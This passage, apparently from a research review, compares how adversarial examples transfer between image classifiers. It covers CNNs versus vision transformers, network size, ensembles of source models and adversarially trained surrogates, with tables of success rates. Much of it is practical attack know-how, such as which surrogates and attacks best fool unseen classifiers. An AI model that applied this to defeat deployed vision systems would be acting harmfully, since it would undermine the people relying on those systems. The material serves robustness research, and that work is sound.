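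Patch size also affects transfer. On CIFAR-10, 84.1% of adversarial examples made on ViT-B-32 fool ViT-B-16, but only 57.1% of those made on ViT-B-16 fool ViT-B-32. The two models have the same number of layers, but ViT-B-32 uses larger patches. An average over vision transformers therefore depends on which ones a study includes.

### Why transformers might resist attacks from CNNs

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi et al., 2021) offers an explanation based on spatial frequency. High frequencies are fine detail that changes from pixel to pixel, and low frequencies are broad, smooth variation. CNNs can learn to use fine patterns that people barely notice but that correlate with the labels. Transformers rely on these patterns less, so high-frequency perturbations should disturb them less.

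To test this, Shao and colleagues computed PGD perturbations, separated them into frequencies with a discrete cosine transform, and kept only the high or the low frequencies. Pure transformers resisted the high-frequency perturbations better than CNNs did. Adding ResNet blocks to a transformer improved its clean accuracy but weakened this resistance. Pretraining on more clean images did not significantly improve robustness, which agrees with the comparison between ViT-B-16 and BiT-50x1.

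The filtered attacks were white-box, so they measure a transformer's robustness to direct attack rather than how often adversarial examples transfer to it. The transformers' advantage in white-box tests also applies only to small perturbations. At a perturbation size of 16/255, PGD reduced the accuracy of all seven ImageNet networks tested by Mahmood and colleagues to zero.

A transformer and a CNN can share many adversarial examples even when transfer between them is low. Mahmood and colleagues attacked the 512-pixel ViT-L-16 and BiT-152x4 together by adding their weighted gradients at every step, after multiplying the transformer's gradient by a map of which parts of the image it attends to. With well-chosen weights, the resulting images, which stayed within the 16/255 budget, reduced accuracy to 13.3% for the transformer and 12.0% for the CNN. Attacks on only one of the two had fooled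 the other on 26.3% or 13.5% of images, depending on the direction.

### Better attacks on transformer sources

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) argue in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* that the same is true of attacks computed on transformers. They computed attacks on three sizes of DeiT, a transformer that trains well on ImageNet alone, using a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. They attacked 5,000 images that ResNet-50 and a small ViT classify correctly, and counted how often the target's predicted label changed.

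A transformer passes an image through a stack of blocks, and a vector called the class token collects information about the label along the way. An ordinary attack uses only the final token. Naseer and colleagues instead send the token from every block through the network's final classifier, which turns one transformer with $n$ blocks into $n$ classifiers. The attack raises their losses together:

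$$\max_{x^{adv}} \sum_{k=1}^{n} J\left(F_k(x^{adv}), y\right) \quad \text{with} \quad \|x^{adv}-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $F_k$ is the first $k$ blocks followed by the classifier. Tokens from the first six blocks are almost useless to the classifier because it was never trained on them. Naseer and colleagues therefore add a small module after each block and train only these modules for one pass over the ImageNet training set. The modules adjust the class token and add information from the image patches.

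The table averages their MI-FGSM results, in percent. VGG-19 and MNASNet are CNNs.

| Source and attack | Four CNN targets | Five transformer targets |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, ordinary | 48.6 | 27.3 |
| MNASNet, ordinary | 52.1 | 38.5 |
| DeiT-B, ordinary | 45.4 | 65.4 |
| DeiT-B, all blocks | 55.3 | 76.6 |
| DeiT-B, all blocks with added modules | 71.2 | 85.4 |

Adversarial examples made on DeiT-B, a vision transformer, fool CNNs nearly as often as those made on VGG-19, itself a CNN, although Naseer and colleagues describe ordinary transfer from transformers to CNNs as only moderate. Against ResNet-152, DeiT-B's examples succeed 44.7% of the time and VGG-19's succeed 47.0% of the time. Transfer from CNNs to transformers is weaker, and VGG-19's examples fool the large ViT-L only 12.8% of the time.

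Their full attack raises DeiT-B's rate on ResNet-152 to 70.2%, which supports their claim that the earlier, lower rates reflect weak attacks rather than a limit of transformers as sources. However, each module they add contains a convolutional block, which may itself help the examples transfer to CNNs. Attacking all blocks without the modules still reaches 54.3%, so the modules explain only part of the improvement. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) also improves transfer to CNNs. Its attack, designed for transformers, ignores the gradients of the attention units and changes only some patches at each step.

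### Are transformers the best sources?

*The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains* is more favourable to transformers and recommends them as the main source for transfer attacks. It compares two ResNets, one ViT and three networks it calls hybrids (DeiT, ConViT and Swin). All six were pretrained on the 1,000-class ImageNet at 224 pixels, which removes two of the confounds in the matrix above. The researchers froze the pretrained weights and trained only a new final layer for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They then ran ten PGD steps with a budget of 4/255 on images that all six networks classified correctly.

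The table shows the paper's scores on CIFAR-100. A high transmissibility means a strong source, and a high receivability means an easy target.

| Networks | Transmissibility | Receivability |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| Three hybrids, average | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Two ResNets, average | 0.59 | 0.96 |

The order was the same on the other two datasets, although the differences on STL-10 were small.

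The scoring favours the ViT as a source because it excludes attacks by a network on itself. The ViT is the hardest target, so its own score is the only one that doesn't include attacks on it. If all six sources were equally strong and the rates depended only on the receivabilities in the table, the ViT's transmissibility would still be about 18% higher than a ResNet's. The actual difference is 49%, so the ViT does seem to be the stronger source here, but by less than 49%.

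Mahmood and colleagues' matrix gives a similar ranking of sources. Averaged over all six targets, examples made on the two 224-pixel transformers transfer at rates of 47% and 51%, those made on the ordinary ResNets at 39% and 41%, and those made on the BiT models at 14% and 16%. The three studies therefore differ less in their rates than in what they compare them with. Mahmood and colleagues compare transfer between groups with the much higher transfer inside most groups, so 44% looks low. Naseer and colleagues compare ordinary attacks with a better one, so 45% looks moderate. The security study compares sources with one another, and the ViT ranks first.

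On ImageNet, ordinary ResNets fool BiT-50x1 more often than transformers do, so the best source depends on the target. The networks in the security study are unusually fragile. Many of its rates reach 100% at a perturbation budget of only 8/255, so the researchers halved the budget. The study counts DeiT as a hybrid because a CNN helped to train it, while Naseer and colleagues trained theirs without a CNN and treat it as a transformer. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) covers the same model families.

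### Has the gap closed?

Wang and colleagues provide the best test because all their attacks use the same ResNet-50 source and a strict budget of 16/255. The table splits the seven ordinary targets into three CNNs and four networks with transformer layers. The rates are error percentages over all images.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | Three CNNs | Four transformers | Gap | ViT alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
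| MI-FGSM | 49.6 | 22.8 | 26.7 | 14.5 |
| DeCoWA | 96.9 | 70.5 | 26.4 | 59.8 |
| MEF | 93.6 | 81.6 | 12.0 | 68.4 |
| OPS | 98.7 | 94.8 | 3.9 | 90.6 |

A stronger attack does not necessarily close the gap between CNNs and transformers. DeCoWA, which bends the image elastically before computing each gradient, raises both averages by nearly 50 points and leaves the gap almost unchanged. MEF, which searches for perturbations whose whole neighbourhood gives a high loss, does slightly worse than DeCoWA on CNNs but 11 points better on transformers. OPS nearly closes the gap, although it still fails four times as often on transformers as on CNNs (5.2% against 1.3%).

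Attacks that train a separate network to produce the perturbation still showed a wide gap in 2025. *NAT* (2025) describes one such attack, trained on VGG-16. With one attempt per image, its transfer rate averages 84.0% across 16 architectures but 25.0% across seven transformers. With 40 attempts, the transformer rate rises to 53.5%.

*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) reports an average transfer rate of 86.5% from ResNet-50 to four transformers of the same types as in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. The best competing attack tested reached 72.8%. The paper's own attack reached 71.3% on ViT-B-16 alone.

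The attack changes a compressed code of the image instead of its pixels. An encoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion produces the code, and a decoder turns the altered code back into an image. For 150 steps, the attack adjusts the code to raise the source model's loss, averaged over four randomly resized and cropped copies of the image. It also smooths the change to the code every ten steps. The decoder tends to produce smooth, low-frequency changes, which Shaar and colleagues credit for the high transfer to transformers. This fits Shao and colleagues' finding that transformers tolerate high-frequency noise.

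The perturbations are also larger than the stated budget of 16/255 suggests, because Shaar and colleagues enforce it with a penalty, which lets pixels exceed it. Average success across all targets stayed between 89.5% and 89.9% as they changed the budget from 4/255 to 32/255. Changing a strict limit by that much would almost certainly have affected success.

Their image-quality figures allow a rough estimate of the true size. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) converts to a root mean square change per pixel:

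$$\mathrm{RMSD} = 255 \times 10^{-\mathrm{PSNR}/20}$$

The average PSNR with ResNet-50 as the source is 22.26 decibels, which gives an RMSD of about 20. Under a strict 16/255 limit, the RMSD could not exceed 16. Some of this change comes from encoding and decoding the image, which gives an RMSD of about 13 even without an attack. With VGG-16 as the source, the attack succeeds 98.4% of the time on average, but the RMSD is about 29.

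The 86.5% rate is therefore not comparable with rates at a strict 16/255 limit, and the low-frequency explanation remains uncertain because the perturbations are both smoother and larger. Comparing attacks at the same RMSD would separate the two effects. OPS is better evidence that the gap has narrowed, since it reaches 94.8% on the same types of transformer within that limit.

### Transfer within each family on medical images

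*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) measured transfer within each family on four sets of medical images: tissue samples, skin lesions, retinas and chest X-rays. It tested four CNNs and three transformers with seven attacks, at perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. The table averages over all these conditions.

| Family | Transfer between different networks | Easiest target | Hardest target |
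|---|---|---|---|
| CNNs | 72.0% to 82.4% | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 |
| Transformers | 91.1% to 93.4% | Little difference | Little difference |

Curl and colleagues conclude that transformers share weaknesses more uniformly than CNNs do, but most of the errors may be unrelated to the attacks. When the budget rose sixteenfold, the average transfer rate stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% for CNNs and between 91.4% and 92.8% for transformers, whereas larger budgets clearly increased transfer in every sweep described earlier that enforced a strict budget.

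Curl and colleagues used networks with ImageNet weights and did not fine-tune them on the medical images. A network that has never learned the medical labels will get most images wrong without any attack. In three of the datasets, which have five, seven or nine classes, random guessing would be wrong 80% to 89% of the time. The reported rates are error rates over all images, so they include mistakes the networks would make without an attack. On chest X-rays, the transformers' error rate averaged 100% across all budgets, including 2/255, which is hard to explain by transfer at such a small budget.

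Mahmood and colleagues' ImageNet matrix is firmer evidence on the same point, because it excludes images that either network misclassifies before the attack. Transfer averages 59% between different transformers and 38% between different CNNs. But the three transformers share a design and a pretraining collection, while only two of the four CNNs had that pretraining. Transfer averages 88% between the two ordinary ResNets, about the same as between the two 224-pixel transformers.

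## Does the size of a network change transfer?

Larger networks are usually harder to fool with adversarial examples made on another network. Examples made on smaller networks sometimes transfer better, but this effect is less consistent and depends on the attack. None of the experiments below varies size alone, so differences in accuracy or training could explain part of either effect. Combining many source networks of any size improves transfer more reliably than using a smaller one.

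### Small and large networks in both roles

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, compared two sizes each of ResNet, DenseNet and VGG. They attacked 5,000 ImageNet images that every network in the experiment classifies correctly, using FGSM and a five-step I-FGSM with a budget of 15/255. The table shows the average I-FGSM rates, in percent, between each network and the four outside its family.

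| Network | As source | As target |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 48.7 | 43.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 42.9 | 31.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 57.8 | 32.2 |
| DenseNet-161 | 55.7 | 26.0 |
| VGG-13 | 16.3 | 53.6 |
| VGG-16 | 16.8 | 51.4 |

The larger network in each family is the harder target. This holds in all 24 comparisons, across both attacks and every source outside the family, although the smallest VGG difference is only 0.1 points.

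The smaller network is the better source in only 14 of the 24 corresponding comparisons. ResNet-18 is a better source than ResNet-101 in seven of eight, but VGG-13 is better than VGG-16 in only two of eight. Architecture family matters far more than size here, since each DenseNet is more than three times as effective a source as either VGG.

### Depth on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Wu and colleagues also trained MNIST networks with zero, two, four or eight hidden layers of 500 units each. The table shows the transfer rates for FGSM at 40/255, in percent.

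| Source layers ↓ / Target layers → | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 62.9 | 62.9 | 64.4 |
| 2 | 52.9 | – | 48.3 | 49.4 |
| 4 | 47.3 | 43.1 | – | 44.8 |
| 8 | 31.2 | 29.2 | 29.0 | – |

Adversarial examples from deeper source networks transfer less well to every target. For any one source, the target's depth changes the transfer rate by less than five points. The paper reports a test accuracy above 98% for all four networks, which is surprising for the one without hidden layers because linear classifiers usually reach about 92% on MNIST. The trend from two to eight layers does not depend on that network.

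On CIFAR-10, with FGSM at 10/255, examples from deeper ResNets fooled a DenseNet less often. The rate was 71.6% for examples from ResNet-20, 65.8% for ResNet-44 and 40.3% for ResNet-56. But when ResNet-20 was the target, examples from ResNet-56 fooled it slightly more often than examples from ResNet-44 did (66.2% against 65.4%). The three ResNets have accuracies between 92.4% and 93.8%, so accuracy probably explains little of the difference in transfer. The results cover only one network of each depth, so the 40.3% could come from an unusual training run.

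A small network also has to be accurate to be a good source. LeNet, an early CNN with few layers, classifies only 76.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Its I-FGSM examples fooled the DenseNet on 30.6% of images, while those from ResNet-20 fooled it on 85.9%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the decision boundaries of accurate networks all lie close to the true boundary between classes, and therefore close to one another.

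### Noisy gradients in deep sources

Wu and colleagues say they cannot fully explain why deeper sources transfer less well, but they show that small irregularities in a source's loss harm transfer. They smooth these out by averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image, much as VMI-FGSM does with nearby points.

Their results for ResNet-34 and ResNet-152 suggest that noisier gradients could explain why deep networks are weak sources. The table averages the transfer rates between each ResNet and three other networks (DenseNet-121, VGG-13 and VGG-19) at a budget of 15/255. Both attacks use 100 gradient computations per image.

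| Network and role | I-FGSM | Smoothed attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 as source | 51.5% | 75.2% |
| ResNet-152 as source | 47.7% | 75.0% |
| ResNet-34 as target | 37.5% | 67.3% |
| ResNet-152 as target | 27.0% | 51.9% |

Smoothing almost removes the smaller network's average advantage as a source, but ResNet-152 remains the harder target. The smoothed attack also takes five large steps while I-FGSM takes 100 small ones, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of smoothing. With smoothing, ResNet-152 is the better source against DenseNet-121, but ResNet-34 is better against both VGGs.

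### Regularisation at a fixed size

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive a formula that separates the roles of source and target. If the target's loss is roughly linear near the image, a perturbation of Euclidean length $\epsilon$ along the source's gradient raises that loss by about

$$\Delta \ell \approx \epsilon \,\|\nabla_x \ell_T\|_2 \cos\theta$$

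Here $\nabla_x \ell_T$ is the gradient of the target's loss, and $\theta$ is the angle between the source's and target's gradients. The length of the source's gradient does not appear because the attacker uses the full budget regardless. A network is therefore a hard target if its gradient is small, and a good source if its gradient points in nearly the same direction as the target's.

Demontis and colleagues tested how a model's "complexity" affects it as a source and as a target. They trained classifiers to distinguish the MNIST digits 8 and 9, using 5,900 images for the targets and another 5,900 for the sources. Their neural networks all had two hidden layers of 50 units. The "high-complexity" version had no weight decay, while the "low-complexity" version had a weight decay of 0.01, which makes the loss smoother. They also trained two versions of each of four other kinds of classifier.

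For all five kinds, the low-complexity version was the better source and was harder to fool in white-box attacks. The p-values are below 0.01 in a two-sided binomial test on ten repetitions, so all ten agreed. Adversarial examples from source models trained on a fifth of the data transferred about as well as those from models trained on all of it.

Both versions of the neural network have the same number of parameters, so this experiment tests regularisation rather than size. Treating low complexity as small size would also give the wrong prediction for targets, because the low-complexity models were harder to fool in this experiment, while the larger networks were harder to fool in the ImageNet comparison.

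*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) offers a possible explanation for the ImageNet result. It found that networks with more capacity had smaller gradients and resisted gradient-based attacks better, as the formula predicts. The extra capacity did not protect against Carlini-Wagner attacks.

### Larger vision transformers

*Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) found that FGSM examples transfer less well within a transformer family as the models grow. It compared a ViT-S with 49 million parameters, a ViT-B with 87 million and a ViT-L with 304 million, along with two sizes of T2T-ViT, a transformer that merges neighbouring patches. Each attack used 1,000 ImageNet images that all the networks in the study classify correctly. Adding layers did not consistently help against white-box attacks,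 so the larger models' resistance to transferred examples does not mean they are robust in general.

Attacks from CNNs also transfer less often to larger models. Yu and colleagues measured transfer rates from ResNet-50 of 3.82% to ViT-S, 2.34% to ViT-B and 1.02% to ViT-L. Mahmood and colleagues found that adversarial examples from ResNet-50 fooled the larger BiT model less than half as often as the smaller one.

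Transfer might depend on the size gap between source and target as well as on the target's size. Aldahdooh and colleagues report weaker transfer both from large to small versions of a model and from small to large. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) likewise found that targeted transfer within a model family depends on the size gap in either direction, not only on the target's strength. Wu and colleagues' untargeted results do not fit this explanation, since examples made on ResNet-56 fooled ResNet-20 more often than they fooled ResNet-44, which is closer in size.

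A large difference in size does not prevent transfer, either. *Defense That Attacks* reports strong transfer, at a perturbation budget of 16/255, from EfficientNet-B0 to EfficientNet-B7, which has about 13 times as many parameters, and from ViT-Tiny to ViT-Base, which has about 15 times as many. The study tested transfer only from smaller networks to larger ones, so it cannot show whether a large source would have done better.

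*Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to comparing sizes within one training method. It tests attacks on 18 transformers with 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters, pretrained by seven self-supervised methods. One attack ignores the labels and pushes the network's internal features as far as possible from those of the clean image. Transfer was more likely between models of different sizes that shared a pretraining method than between models pretrained differently, but even then it was inconsistent.

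Pulfer and colleagues also found that direct attacks on features work better against smaller models, and suggest that this is because smaller models have fewer features. On an image-retrieval task, the attack cut the score from 82.1 to 0.6 for the smallest DINOv2 model and from 85.2 to 7.4 for the largest. These are white-box results, so they do not measure transfer.

### What else changes with size

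Larger networks usually differ from smaller ones in several other ways:

- **Accuracy.** In Aldahdooh and colleagues' study, ViT-S classifies 77.9% of ImageNet images correctly, ViT-B 81.8% and ViT-L 83.1%. Even on images that all the networks classify correctly, the more accurate network may be more confident, so a perturbation has further to push the image.
- **Training data and method.** The developers of DINOv2 trained its largest model first and then trained the smaller ones to imitate it. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that attack success falls with the logarithm of the parameter count, from nearly 50% for ResNet-50 to below 15% for the largest DINOv2. These two networks differ in architecture and pretraining as well as size. The average also covers random noise and ordinary image corruptions, so it is not a transfer rate.
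- **Design.** Names such as ViT-S do not refer to one fixed network. Aldahdooh and colleagues' ViT-S has 49 million parameters, while the ViT-S models that Pulfer and colleagues tested have 21 million.

Some experiments change the size of both networks at once. Mądry and colleagues found that attacks transferred less well between two wide adversarially trained networks than between two simpler ones. We can't tell from this result whether the wide networks were worse sources, harder targets or both.

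A controlled experiment would train one architecture at several sizes, varying depth and width separately, with the same images, resolution, patch size, augmentation and weight decay. Each size would need several random seeds, because retraining alone can stop many examples from transferring. Testing every size as both source and target, and against a fixed set of networks outside the family, would separate the effects of source size and target size from the effect of the gap between them.

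Accuracy would still be a problem, because larger networks trained in the same way are usually more accurate. Stopping their training early could equalise accuracy, but the networks would then have trained for different lengths of time. The experiment would therefore need two versions, one with equal training and one with equal accuracy. It should also use at least one attack that smooths the gradient, since Wu and colleagues' source effect almost disappeared with smoothing.

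### Attacking many networks together

Instead of choosing a larger or smaller source, an attacker can combine several, usually by minimising their average loss. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, used up to 64 source networks. (They are not the Liu and Chen of the 2016 study.) They attacked 100 images at a budget of 8/255, aiming for one of five labels such as "cat" or "car", and tested the results on seven other classifiers. The success rate followed

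$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C$$

where $T$ is the number of sources, and $\alpha$ and $C$ are constants fitted to the results. Every doubling of $T$ therefore adds the same number of percentage points. Going from 1 source to 2 helps as much as going from 32 to 64, although the second step needs 32 more networks.

The main attack, SSA-CWA, randomly alters the image's frequencies and searches for perturbations that work on all the source models. In one comparison, it made three target models classify 58% to 79% of images as "car". In the 2016 study, targeted attacks from a single source model succeeded on at most 4% of images, even with larger perturbations.

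The fitted lines differ from the measured rates by about five to six percentage points, according to the paper's mean squared errors. Sampling only 100 images can cause errors of about that size, so the results are consistent with a logarithm or a slightly different curve. The rates also cannot rise past 100%, and untargeted attacks reach that limit so easily that Liu and colleagues lowered the perturbation budget to 2/255 to see the trend.

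Liu and colleagues also prove that, if the sources are independent random draws from all possible classifiers, the attack's average loss approaches the best achievable value at a rate of $1/T$. Public ImageNet models are not independent, and the paper uses the proof only to motivate the logarithmic rule.

The benefit of adding source networks depends on the attack. As Liu and colleagues added networks to MI-FGSM, the networks' gradients increasingly cancelled out, and the attack's success rate rose more slowly than that of attacks designed to reduce this cancellation.

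Adding sources also makes it more likely that one of them resembles the target, so the choice of networks should matter as well as the number. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* supports this, recommending as many sources as the attacker's resources allow, but covering different training methods before different architecture families. Removing an architecture family usually weakened transfer to the other families. Removing all the sources trained one way, ordinarily or adversarially, had little effect on targets trained the other way.

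## Does adversarial training raise or lower transfer?

Adversarial training protects a network well against adversarial examples from ordinary networks, but less well against those from other adversarially trained networks. Attacks on adversarially trained networks therefore usually transfer better from other adversarially trained networks than from ordinary ones. Two large recent studies disagree about which of the two transfers better to ordinary networks. The most likely reason is that one study used sources with mild adversarial training and the other used sources with strong adversarial training.

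Adversarial training attacks the network throughout its training and teaches it to classify the altered images correctly. It looks for the weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon_{\text{train}}} J_\theta(x+\delta,y)\right]$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, and $J_\theta$ is the loss of the network with weights $\theta$. An attack such as PGD approximates the inner maximum. The training budget $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$ controls how robust the network becomes. It is separate from the budget of a later transfer attack, and the two studies use different values for both budgets.

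### Small sources at a budget of 16/255

*Defense That Attacks* tests transfer from four small source networks (DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny) to eight larger targets, including ResNet-152, EfficientNet-B7 and ViT-Base. Each network has an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, which gives four groups of 32 source-target pairs. The paper tests these pairs on 2,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

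They used an attack called momentum integrated gradients (MIG). It replaces the gradient at the image with an average over $s = 20$ darker copies, from nearly black to full brightness, and weights each pixel by its value:

$$IG_i = x_i \cdot \frac{1}{s}\sum_{k=1}^{s} \frac{\partial f\left(\tfrac{k}{s}x\right)}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $f$ is the source's output and $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$. MIG then accumulates these values from step to step, as MI-FGSM does with gradients.

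The paper's main comparison uses the target's accuracy under attack without correcting for clean accuracy, which is lower for adversarially trained networks. The appendix lists each target's clean accuracy, so the table below can include this correction.

| Source → target | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Drop in points | Share of clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained → adversarially trained | 64.3% | 13.16% | 51.2 | 80% |
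| Adversarially trained → ordinary | 78.3% | 26.58% | 51.7 | 66% |
| Ordinary → ordinary | 78.3% | 32.88% | 45.4 | 58% |
| Ordinary → adversarially trained | 64.3% | 48.09% | 16.2 | 25% |

Adversarial examples from adversarially trained sources lower accuracy by almost the same number of percentage points on adversarially trained targets as on ordinary ones. The adversarially trained targets end at 13% accuracy, compared with 27% for ordinary targets, but because they start lower, they also lose a larger share of their starting accuracy.

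The correction does not affect comparisons between sources, because both kinds of source attack the same targets. Examples from adversarially trained sources lower accuracy more than examples from ordinary sources do, by 34.9 points on adversarially trained targets and by 6.3 points on ordinary targets.

The smaller advantage is fairly consistent. On ordinary targets, examples from the adversarially trained version of the source lower accuracy more in 27 of the 32 pairs. Four of the five exceptions involve closely related networks, such as DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201 or ViT-Tiny and ViT-Base. But nearly half of the average gain comes from MobileNetV2, whose examples lower accuracy by 11.9 points more after adversarial training, compared with only 3.1 points more for EfficientNet-B0.

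### Defended and undefended models at smaller budgets

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine attacks across 181 models. They took their defended models from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks built to resist adversarial examples, and used the least robust, median and most robust model for each dataset as defended sources. They limited perturbations to 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

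The table shows error rates over all images, in percent, averaged over the nine attacks. For defended sources, it gives the highest of the three averages.

| Source → target | ImageNet, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack → undefended | 24.22 | 5.98 |
| Undefended → undefended | 57.43 | 77.41 |
| Defended → undefended | 32.38 | 28.21 |
| No attack → defended | 28.34 | 12.28 |
| Undefended → defended | 30.04 | 14.82 |
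| Defended → defended | 32.72 | 21.28 |

In both studies, adversarial examples from defended sources transfer better to defended targets. The results conflict for undefended ImageNet targets. In this study, undefended sources add 33.2 points of error, while the best defended source adds 8.2. *Defense That Attacks* reports that adversarially trained sources transfer better.

### Source, attack or budget?

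The choice of sources could explain some of the conflict. Fenaux and colleagues compared defended and undefended sources with different architectures, so a weak result for a defended source might come from its architecture. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) avoided this problem by using ordinary and robust versions of one architecture, WideResNet-101-2, for its single-source attacks. It used ImageNet at 4/255 and counted how often the target's prediction changed.

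Against an ordinary ResNet-50, MI-FGSM succeeded on 51.6% of images with the ordinary source and 16.0% with the robust one. Across eleven attacks, ordinary sources did better by an average of 35.2 points. The gap was similar, at 33.6 points, without the two attacks that also query the target and combine several sources. Differences in architecture are therefore unlikely to explain the poor results of robust sources.

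The attack is also an unlikely explanation. Fenaux and colleagues did not test MIG, but undefended sources did better against undefended targets in 17 of their 18 combinations of attack and dataset. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) found in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* that adversarially trained sources can beat ordinary ones with plain PGD instead of MIG.

They also tested the effect of the attack budget. The table shows average success rates against four ordinary targets on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Both sources are ResNet-50s, and each rate is an average over three training runs.

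| Attack budget | Ordinary source | Adversarially trained source | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 11.3% | 16.6% | 5.3 |
| 8/255 | 27.1% | 58.1% | 31.0 |
| 16/255 | 59.1% | 97.1% | 38.0 |

The adversarially trained source's advantage shrinks at small budgets but does not disappear. On CIFAR-10, with ResNet-18 sources, the average gain at 4/255 is less than two points, and against DenseNet-121 the adversarially trained source does 5.4 points worse. A small budget can therefore explain a weak or mixed advantage, but it does not seem to explain a 25-point disadvantage like the one in Fenaux and colleagues' ImageNet results.

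### Mild and strong adversarial training

The strength of the training explains more. *Defense That Attacks* uses a training budget of only 2/255. Under a direct PGD attack at 4/255, its adversarially trained sources keep 7% to 14% accuracy (13% for the ResNet-50). A ResNet-50 from RobustBench keeps 35% at the same budget against AutoAttack, usually a harder test, and the best model that Djilani and colleagues list keeps nearly 60%. Fenaux and colleagues drew their sources from this more robust group of models.

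Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, varied the strength of adversarial training while keeping the architecture and the attack fixed. They used ten ResNet-50s, one trained normally and nine adversarially trained with increasing budgets. Each budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation (its L2 norm), with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacks were targeted, ran for 300 steps, and had a budget of 16/255 per pixel value, the same as in *Defense That Attacks*.

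The table shows how often the target predicted the attacker's chosen label, in percent, for three of the sources. CLIP is the model that matches images with captions.

| Training budget of the source (L2) | Eight ordinary CNNs, average | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 43.2 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 72.6 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 57.4 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

Transfer success against CNNs peaks when the source model's adversarial training budget is about 0.1, then falls as the source becomes more robust, including at budgets above 1. Transformers are most vulnerable to somewhat more robust sources. Springer and colleagues found that slightly robust sources improved untargeted attacks as well as targeted ones.

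This could reconcile the two recent studies, with mild training improving a source for use against ordinary targets and strong training making it worse. The training budgets are hard to compare directly, since *Defense That Attacks* limits the change to each pixel value and Springer and colleagues limit the total length. A rough conversion is possible for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values. Changing every value by 2/255 gives a perturbation of length

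$$\frac{2}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 3.04$$

The corresponding length for 4/255 is about 6.1. These are upper limits, because most perturbations within a pixel budget are shorter.

Springer and colleagues also measured how well each source's perturbations control a target's internal features. They altered one image until the source's features resembled those of a second image, then checked whether the target's features did too. The source trained with a budget of 3 did better than the ordinary ResNet-50 on four of the eight CNNs and worse on the other four. The source trained with a budget of 5 did worse on six. The sources in *Defense That Attacks* are therefore probably at or below the level of robustness where the benefit disappears, and stronger training could easily exceed it.

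The LGV attack continues training the source at a high learning rate and attacks the networks it collects along the way. Fenaux and colleagues found that, starting from the most robust ImageNet source, LGV caused a 56.2% error rate on undefended targets, while none of the other eight attacks exceeded 34.0%. Djilani and colleagues found that the extra training had reduced the robust accuracy of their own LGV networks to zero. The defended source apparently became effective against undefended targets because it lost its defence, although LGV also benefits from attacking several networks together.

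A direct test would be to adversarially train the same architectures at several strengths, then attack them all with the same untargeted attacks at budgets of both 4/255 and 16/255. Without that test, training strength is the best-supported explanation, and the attack budget probably adds to its effect.

### Why a little robustness helps

Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to the source's smoothness (how little its gradient changes as the image changes) and to the similarity between the source's and target's gradients, which is the cosine in Demontis and colleagues' formula.

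Adversarial training makes the loss smoother. If the loss is at a local minimum for a training image, its gradient there is zero, and for a perturbation of Euclidean length up to $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$ the worst case is approximately

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon_{\text{train}}} J(x+\delta,y) \approx J(x,y) + \frac{1}{2}\sigma\,\epsilon_{\text{train}}^2$$

The number $\sigma$ is the loss's greatest curvature in any direction around the image. Training to reduce the left-hand side therefore also reduces this curvature, and a larger training budget puts more weight on reducing it. Lower curvature should help transfer, since Wu and colleagues found that small irregularities in a source model's loss make transfer worse.

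Adversarial training also moves the source's gradients away from those of ordinary networks. Zhang and colleagues found that as the training budget grows, smoothness improves quickly at first and then levels off, while gradient similarity keeps falling. This would explain why transfer to ordinary targets rises and then declines in their experiments.

Other ways of smoothing a network support this account. Zhang and colleagues trained sources without adversarial examples, using a penalty on how strongly the outputs respond to changes in pixel values. On ImageNette at 4/255, these sources averaged a success rate of 26.5%, compared with 16.6% for the adversarially trained source. An attacker of ordinary targets may therefore do better with a source smoothed this way than with an adversarially trained one.

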